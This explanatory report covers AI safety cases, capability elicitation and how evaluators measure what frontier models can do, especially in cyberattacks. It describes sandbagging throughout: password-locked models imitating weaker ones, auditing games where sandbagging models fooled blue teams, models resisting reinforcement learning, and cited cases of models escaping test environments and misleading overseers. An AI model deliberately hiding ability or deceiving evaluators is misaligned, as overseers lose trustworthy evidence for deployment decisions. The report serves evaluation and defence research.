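Developers still need to argue from failures, because they have to decide whether to release a model. They can present their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In an inability argument, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

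Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. The authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and from AISI. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the later steps in more detail. Together they give an argument with five premises:

1. The developer has identified the easiest ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
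2. A model that could cause harm in those ways would do well on the chosen test tasks.
3. The model scored below the danger level, and the tests and the level were sound.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker would.
5. The model was not holding back.

Developers start with the easiest routes to harm because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. One example in the template is a model that helps someone with technical skills but no security training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But a list of known attacks leaves out new ones and those that governments keep secret. Goemans and colleagues reply that developers should consult national security agencies, watch for new kinds of attack after release, and have a plan for taking the model offline. They concede that harm might come too fast for these measures to work and that developers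 have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Taking the model offline is also impossible for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

The template uses hacking puzzles as stand-ins for real attacks. A developer under commercial pressure could choose puzzles that its model happens to do badly on. Testing skills separately could also miss what a model can do by combining them. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks. Failure is stronger evidence that a model can't cause a harm when the test tasks are clearly easier than causing it, as they are in METR's replication study.

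To set the danger level, testers need to know how people of varying skill score on the same tasks. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, so a level based on their scores may be wrong. Experiments on people remain the best available method, and the template adds expert judgement, as well as independent review to catch plain errors in running the tests.

To support the premise about attackers, testers must try hard to bring out the model's abilities. For skilled attackers, the template calls for testers to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and to keep improving them until they see no more avoidable failures and further work gains little. Even so, a state might train the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that the testers don't have. To allow for this, the template sets the danger level low enough to leave a safety margin.

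Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the labour and skill of the testers with those of the attackers they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents, and it can read the same published research. But no team can represent everyone who will ever work on improving an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can rerun the tests as methods improve. If people can download the model, the test result gradually goes out of date, and by then it is too late to act on a new one.

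High confidence is hard to reach because all five premises have to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small part of the cyber template with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that developers could often justify such figures, but noted that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence than a single chain.

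If each of the five premises has an independent 90% chance of holding, all of them hold 59% of the time. If any broken premise would let a capable model fail the tests, a capable model fails 41% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the 30% prior that the model is capable then falls only to 15%. An inability argument can therefore look thorough at each step and still provide little more evidence than the weak test.

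### Could the model be holding back?

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal for safety reasons because a sandbagging model has the ability and strategically suppresses it only in some contexts. Someone may have instructed or trained the model to do this, or the behavior may come from goals it picked up in training.

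In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Redwood Research also thought the models of the time could barely reason their way to such a strategy. This was a good argument then, but it is much weaker now. By 2025, frontier models could recognise tests, behave differently in them and imitate weaker systems, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of models that broke out of their test environments and misled their overseers.

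Redwood Research offers two other signs that a model is not sandbagging: its scores follow the trend of earlier models (though many abilities don't follow a smooth trend), and it solves easy problems more often than hard ones. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, the dip in its scores may stand out, and if it sandbags on many, the developer's ordinary training is likely to remove the habit. But evaluators can only notice a dip if they know what score to expect, and for unfamiliar tasks they don't.

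Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether people are faking memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers scores at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and almost never as few as 10. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that had been instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers, so the test would have missed them.

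If evaluators can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, they can try to train it away. For this to work, the model must also sandbag on the training examples, and the training must then stop the sandbagging. Redwood Research gives an example in which the first condition fails. A developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, and that is one of the test tasks, the training won't stop it. Training on the tested task avoids this problem, but it may teach the model the skill rather than reveal that the model already had it.

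The second condition can fail because people can't show the model what good performance looks like. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. A model could defeat this by never making a good attempt, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research replies that humans could suggest a strategy and check whether the model follows it. That assumes somebody knows a good strategy, which is least likely for the most advanced abilities.

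### Password-locked models

Researchers can test how well training removes sandbagging if they have a model whose hidden ability they know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password. They then tried to recover that ability without the password in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding errors in code.

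Prompts raised scores only when they contained something very close to the password. Adding examples of correct answers did not help.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked far better. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, in which the demonstrations came from an earlier version of Claude.

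Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and finding errors. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text instead of poor answers, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

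These password locks may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that arises naturally, because a password is a simple rule added at the end of training. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried to recover abilities from password-locked models in their 2025 study, *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues cite that study as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples recovers hidden abilities. They also cite it as a case in which training a model not to refuse recovered hidden ability.

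### AISI's auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding something. AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could work this out themselves. In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team trained two of the five models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless they saw a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak did so only on hacking puzzles. The other three models were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, both odd habits meant to attract suspicion. Yew was the small Llama model, padded to look bigger.

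In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two harmful models.

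Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its mistakes were the ones a weaker model would make. Yew's repeated errors looked suspicious, because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also flagged Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result.

In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned each suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This exposed Cedar and partly cleared Maple, which brought the total to two correct out of five. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

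| Method | Cedar | Oak, on hacking puzzles | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Little gain | 8 points | Some gained more than Cedar |
| Training on one example of the tested task | Full recovery | 35 points | Sometimes 10 points, more at tic-tac-toe |
| Training on one example of another task | 17 points on hacking puzzles, 41 at tic-tac-toe | Almost none | Some gains |
| Training not to refuse | None | None | None |

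The researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging. On tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, the best noisy version scored about 9% higher than the original on average. On tasks where they performed normally, it scored about 4% higher, so the difference was too small to be much use.

Cedar and Oak illustrate both sides of Redwood Research's dilemma. Training on almost any task exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but exposing Oak, which sandbagged narrowly, required training on the right task. If a model hides its abilities as well as Cedar did, P(F | C) stays high however many prompts the evaluators try, so a failure under prompting alone should hardly change the estimate of a forecaster who takes sandbagging seriously.

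One correct demonstration recovered the full hidden ability of both models, but it wasn't a reliable way to tell which models had been hiding ability, because harmless models sometimes improved too. This matters less for estimating danger, because an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. But the higher score can also mislead. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so much of the gain from training did not come from undoing sandbagging.

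Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now but warn against relying on it for long. They studied only a few purpose-built models, using tests with clear right answers. Work published in 2026 supports the warning. Finke and colleagues built test models whose hidden abilities were harder to draw out than those of password-locked models, through both prompting and further training, and the models in *Exploration Hacking* resisted reinforcement learning. Elicitation is also improving. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, disabling selected parts of a model recovered more of the hidden ability and left its honest performance nearly intact.

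Redwood Research points out that experiments like these can only measure how much ability has been recovered by comparing it with a level researchers have already seen. If a model has a skill that nobody has ever brought out, evaluators have no password to unlock it, so they can't measure how much they missed.

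## How much more could the same model do?

Evaluators can still learn something about what a test missed by improving the model's setup and recording how much its score rises. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with a better setup. If better setups usually add a few percentage points, an agent that solved 2% of its tasks is far from solving most of them, but if they sometimes add forty points, someone with a better setup might succeed with the same model.

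### Where the gap comes from

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can show the model some solved examples, ask it to work step by step, or break the task into parts. Anybody with an account can do this, and the model can do much of the work itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had a hacking agent rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt. The agent solved more puzzles this way than by trying again with the same instructions.

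Tools let a model do some tasks that no prompt could make possible. A model without a command line can't break into a server, however well it understands the attack. Most of the tools are ordinary software, so they cost little. But a tool can also raise a model's score without improving its ability. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a benchmark of 731 programming tasks from real projects. One leading model with internet access copied the published solution from GitHub word for word in 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those 351 tasks once the researchers blocked the site.

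A better scaffold uses the same model and tools differently. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold runs only the highest-rated action. Building a scaffold like this takes programming skill but no special hardware, and many scaffolds are free to download. The expense is in running it, because every extra copy of the model uses more tokens.

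Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Wei and colleagues trained an open-weight model on just 33 transcripts of its own successes at puzzles, and it got better at similar puzzles it had not seen. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. Customers of a closed model can use only whatever fine-tuning service its developer offers.

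Repeated attempts help if the attacker can tell when one has worked and can tolerate the failures. Someone who has copied a file of scrambled passwords can keep guessing until the money runs out, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. The same agent is therefore more dangerous to some targets than to others, so a test that allows ten attempts may overstate the danger to a target that allows one.

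A larger token budget lets a single attempt run longer, which helps if the agent was still making progress when its tokens ran out. Raising the budget takes money but no skill. A government can pay for far longer runs than a lone criminal or most evaluators can, so a test with a small budget is least informative about the best-funded attackers.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR tried to separate what a developer's training adds to a model from what outsiders can add afterwards. It built agents on versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service, or answering hard science questions using a browser. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and its success rate had stopped rising by that point.

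The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text solved 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold without changing the model. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. With these changes, the agent solved 38% of the tasks.

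OpenAI's training thus added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained when it ran on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scaffolding uplift, meaning the part of an improvement that comes from a better scaffold with the model unchanged, was about 8 points and not statistically significant. (Even those 8 points include some training, because the second model was a fine-tuned copy of the first.)

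A scaffold can also make an agent worse. METR tried a version of Auto-GPT from August 2023, and it did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. ChaosGPT ran on an earlier version of Auto-GPT, so its model might have done more with a much simpler scaffold.

METR gave several reasons its estimates might be too high. It had included some kinds of task only after seeing a similar agent succeed at them, which exaggerates the differences between agents of about that level, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But the estimates might also be too low, because few of the tasks were dangerous and OpenAI's training may have left more unused ability in skills it didn't target. METR also had no access to GPT-4's weights and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service.

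These models and percentages are now far out of date, but the experiment still shows how badly a test run too early can underestimate a model. A test of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions would have missed about five sixths of what the finished model could do in the same scaffold.

### Gains measured in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with eight points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a technique improves the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power C. If reaching the same score without the technique would take a larger amount of training compute, C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as using five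 times the computing power in training would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked out gains from results that other researchers had published.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
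| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times higher |

The figure for LATS comes from comparing GPT-3.5 inside the scaffold with GPT-4 given an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5 scored higher, although Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much computing power to train GPT-4. The scaffold therefore improved performance on that benchmark by more than a tenfold increase in training computing power did.

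Where they had no such pair of models, they assumed that a score rises by the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. In one mathematics test, a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher, while a better way of training the checker added 8 points. On that assumption, the better training method was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

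Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Very few organisations could spend that much, but many could afford to improve a model someone else had trained.

The unit has serious weaknesses. If extra training barely raises the score on a benchmark, even a small improvement from another technique will look enormous. On one set of mathematics problems, the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of their estimates from this method implausibly high. The unit also can't be used for tasks like browsing the web, which a bare model can't attempt however much training it has had. The gains in the table can't be multiplied together, because several techniques applied to the same task probably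 bring diminishing returns. The estimates are good evidence that cheap improvements could be large in 2023, but too rough to apply to a particular model today.

In 2025, Wei and colleagues measured how much a small computing budget could improve an agent's performance. Their open-weight model solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles from a high school competition in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36, they raised that success rate by more than 40%, to above 80%. The gains were largest when the agent could start again after a failure, so part of the improvement comes from allowing several attempts instead of one.

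### What a much larger token budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of a wide range of models with budgets far above the usual ones, which few evaluators had tried before. The team ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (programming), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). They added existing AISI results from 71 hacking puzzles and one cyber range, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models, though not every model took every test.

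They used one simple scaffold throughout and three techniques to get more from each model:

1. They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and to 50 or 100 million in the hacking tests.
2. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The agent could then carry on after it would otherwise have filled its context window.
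3. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts on the main benchmarks it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved. The attempt ended early if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table compares the scores at these budgets with the same runs' scores at a typical published budget. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if, at the limit, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

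| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One without feedback, two with it |
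| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. The gains are measured from the top of the usual range, though some published tests stop at less than a million tokens. This doesn't explain HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and one 600 times larger still made almost no difference. More tokens seem to help when an agent can use them to search, run something, see the result and try another way.

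All ten models that tried the hacking puzzles were still improving when AISI stopped them at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on the cyber range at 100 million. A model that failed these tests might therefore have succeeded with more tokens, even though the budgets were already very large.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points either side of the average. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single problem could change that result noticeably.

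### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model's ability

McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models scored higher. A newer model might solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. They checked this on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the cyber range because it is a single task. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on four. On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newly solved tasks were mainly the hard ones.

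Hard tasks tend to take more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the tasks where a newer model has its advantage. Suppose an old model can solve 30 tasks out of 100, each within one million tokens, and a new model can solve the same 30 plus another 20 that take five million tokens each. If the test stops at one million tokens per task, both models score 30, even though the new model can solve 50. Similarly, on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as the token budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. Scores at a small fixed budget would therefore understate progress between models.

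Older models tend to gain more from extra answers and separate attempts. Letting the agent submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models usually gained less from this because they got more tasks right the first time. McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, which raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% but added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models benefited less from this on all five benchmarks, and a few of the newest did better with one long attempt. These trends are tentative because they are based on only six models.

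The scoring was generous, counting a task as solved if any of the agent's answers was right, even if the agent later changed its answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. For many attacks the generous rule is realistic, because an attacker who tries a stolen password finds out immediately whether it works. It is less realistic for medical advice, because a patient given five answers can't tell which one is right.

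McFadyen and colleagues describe all their results as a cautious lower bound, because they tried only one scaffold and kept their methods simple. A scaffold designed for a single benchmark might do better, but how much better is in dispute.

### Do scaffolds matter less than they used to?

There is some evidence that the choice of scaffold mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected software engineering scores from several scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored from 33.6% to 53.6%. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%, although it combines two models and covers fewer scaffolds.

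A range in percentage points also shrinks as scores approach 100%. Comparing the odds of success allows for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds were about 2.3 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst, and the Opus models' odds were about 1.3 times as high. So the effect of the scaffold shrank, but not by as much as the percentages suggest.

METR's February 2026 comparison supports the same conclusion. METR normally tests agents in Triframe or in ReAct, a very simple scaffold in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Critics suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better because companies had put so much work into them. So METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared their time horizons with those it had measured in its own scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent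 completes at a stated success rate.

Neither commercial scaffold clearly beat the one METR compared it with. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code had needed more tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

The transcripts suggest that the commercial products did no better because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex would stop and offer to do more, though no user was there to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the end even after it had turned out badly. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could help moderately. METR also tested plain GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, but thought it unlikely that this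 version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the scaffold (or harness) made a large difference to recent models' scores. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5's score varied by up to 11 percentage points between scaffolds, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's score varied by 15. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

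The same model scored almost ten points higher with Claude Code in one comparison and no higher in the other. The tasks were different, but the scaffold Claude Code was compared with probably matters more, since METR's may be better than the standard one for SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the ten points could also come from agents finding published solutions, which Dan and colleagues found was possible in the original version of that benchmark. On their repaired version, changing the scaffold around open-weight models affected the cost of a run more than the accuracy. But the systems they list score between 87% and 99% there, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help.

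Small tests can make the effect of a scaffold look larger than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on customer service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds, a difference of four tasks out of 15. When the researchers repeated one of the other tests without changing anything, the score changed by two tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had far more data, from 22 benchmarks. They estimated how closely model rankings from two different scaffolds would agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. They also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without increasing how many it solves. Adding tasks hardly reduces the uncertainty about the rankings, because it comes from having tried too few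 scaffolds, and many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three.

The evidence suggests that a bad scaffold can still hold back a good model, but an elaborate scaffold helps little more than a good simple one, at least for programming. If a recent model fails in one unfamiliar scaffold, the scaffold may be the cause, but a forecaster should look for another cause if the model fails in two or three good scaffolds with plenty of tokens.

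### Is there a large stock of unused ability?

Researchers disagree about how much more released models could do if people learned to use them better. Those who think they could do a lot more point out that people were still discovering what GPT-3 could do long after its release, and that AI companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the last one. They expect that in three years people will know techniques that nobody knows today, and will be able to apply them to any open-weight model released now. If they are right, a model may already be past a danger level even though its test results put it safely below.

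Sceptics reply that developers now do most of this work themselves. Reinforcement learning already draws out much of the ability that was easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task used in training. Those who work with these models also find that many failures look like a lack of understanding, which no scaffold would fix. And a prompt with detailed instructions for one task can raise the score because the person who wrote it has done some of the thinking.

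METR's 2024 results partly support each side. Outsiders gained little from a better scaffold, as the sceptics would expect. But OpenAI gained a great deal by training the same raw model further, and later training methods, such as those behind reasoning models, got still more out of language models than people expected at the time. Reaching the unused ability took a developer's training, which is a reason to worry more about open-weight and stolen models, which others can train further, than about models that people can use only through a company's servers.

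If models could do far more than they have shown, it should be possible to bring a year-old model up to today's level without training a new one. The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that giving the old model more tokens wouldn't be enough. On FrontierMath, the oldest models stopped improving at token budgets where most of the newer ones were still gaining.

A model probably has much more room to improve on some tasks than on others. Companies earn a lot from coding agents and have put far more effort into them than into agents that run a shop. When Claude ran a vending machine business at a loss, Anthropic thought that many of Claude's mistakes happened because it needed more scaffolding, including better tools. One way to allow for this is to assume that a model could eventually do as well on messy tasks as it already does on tasks its developer trained it for. This gives a rough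 upper estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because it relies on matching the difficulty of very different tasks and could fail if models became good at hiding what they can do.

Hacking is similar to programming in this respect, so we expect a clever scaffold to reveal fairly little new hacking ability in a well-trained model. But a bigger token budget might reveal a good deal, since all ten models were still improving on AISI's puzzles as they used more tokens.

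### What evaluators do and should report

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that AISI's researchers wrote to make their experiments comparable. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They take care that the agent hasn't already seen the answers and that the tasks they tune it on don't differ from the test in ways that distort the result. They then correct glaring failures, check that the agent is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI admits elicitation is still partly a craft, and treats some of its advice as provisional.

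The protocol also covers whose abilities a test is meant to represent. Attackers differ in how well they can set up an agent, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can buy. An expert will notice when an agent's answer is wrong and ask again, but a novice may not. The same model therefore has a different elicitation gap for each kind of attacker, and a single score can't describe them all. AISI also hopes to use elicitation for forecasting, on the theory that what a model can do today with a lot of help may show what later models will do with less.

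METR (2024) published guidelines that divide the failures left after basic elicitation into three groups. Some are spurious, such as a refusal, a bug, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Evaluators should either repair these and rerun the task or count the task as a success. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Evaluators should try to fix these on a separate set of practice tasks, but if the same problem appears in the final test, it counts as a failure. The rest are trade-offs, where a fix for one task would cause failures in another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. Evaluators can repair these failures in the final test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

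METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. But they let outsiders check an evaluator's judgement by reading the failed transcripts and asking whether each failure was really hard to fix.

A pass rate alone doesn't show how much further engineering would improve the agent, as AISI has pointed out. For readers to estimate the gap, an evaluation report needs to include:

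- the exact model, scaffold and tools, and whether the score is meant to describe that whole system or the model in general, since Hardy and colleagues found scores much more reliable for ranking systems than for ranking models;
- the score at several token budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest one;
- how many attempts and answers the agent had, and whether it learned which were correct;
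- everything the testers tried in order to raise the score, including what didn't work;
- the reason for each failure that remained;
- the kind of attacker the test represents.

METR's guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and that their safety margin, the gap between measured capability and the level they judge dangerous, is wide enough to cover later improvements. To check these declarations afterwards, a second team can try to beat the score with the same model, and evaluators can compare how much more people eventually get out of the model with the margin they had allowed.

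## What does a failing agent's partial progress show?

An agent that fails at the first step of a task gets the same pass rate, zero, as one that fails at the last. Evaluators therefore record how far failed attempts got, and some use these partial results to estimate success rates that are too low to observe directly.

### The arithmetic of a 32-step task

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. As in the earlier 20-step example, suppose an agent must get every step right and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it finishes with probability p^32 and completes an average of p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) steps before its first error.

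| Success rate per step | Attempts that finish all 32 steps | Average steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Raising per-step reliability from 80% to 90% halves the error rate, but a tester would probably miss the improvement, because an agent at 90% still has about a 70% chance of failing all of ten attempts. Going from 90% to 98% raises the share of finished attempts from 3% to 52%. A tester who counted only finished attempts would see no agent complete the task and then, perhaps one or two models later, see the best agent complete it more often than not.

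Each time the error rate per step halves, the probability of finishing rises to roughly its square root. If an agent starts with a 90% chance of success at each step, three halvings raise its probability of finishing from 3% to 19%, then 44%, then 67%. The average number of steps completed starts rising much sooner. It goes from 4 to 9 while the pass rate is still close to zero, so partial progress can give an earlier warning than completed attacks.

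These figures depend on how finely the testers divide the task, so a claim that an agent is "90% reliable" means little until we know how much work counts as one step. McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI also groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones. An agent that is 90% reliable at each milestone would finish 39% of its attempts, compared with 3% for an agent that is 90% reliable at each step.

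### When the steps are not independent

Real agents can notice and repair their errors. If an agent gets 90% of steps right the first time and repairs half of its errors, its reliability per step is 95%, and it finishes a 32-step task in 19% of attempts. If it learns to repair 80% of its errors, it finishes 52% of attempts, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

The security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or fix problems they caused themselves. High scores on separate skills can therefore make an agent look closer to completing an attack than it is.

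A single hard step can also hold back an agent that is good at everything else. If an agent is 99% reliable on 31 steps of a 32-step task but succeeds only 2% of the time on the other, it finishes 1.5% of its attempts. Making the 31 easy steps perfect would increase this only to 2%, whereas raising the success rate on the hard step to 50% would increase it to 37%.

These situations can produce the same average number of completed steps. For example, two agents could both average 16 steps out of 32. One always stops after step 16 because it can't do step 17, so it won't finish until it gains that skill. The other is about 95.3% reliable at every step and stops somewhere different each time. By the formula above, it should already be finishing about 22% of its attempts. A forecaster needs to know where each attempt ended, because attempts that all stop in the same place suggest a missing skill,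 while scattered stopping points suggest unreliability, which small improvements can fix.

An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that starts again after every failure with one that keeps each milestone it has passed. If a task has four milestones and each try at a milestone has a 10% chance of success, then with 40 tries at milestones, the first agent finishes about 0.3% of the time and the second about 58%. While success is still rare, doubling the number of tries doubles the first agent's chance of finishing but multiplies the second's by about 16. An attacker in an undefended network can usually keep what it has gained, while defenders may force it to start over.

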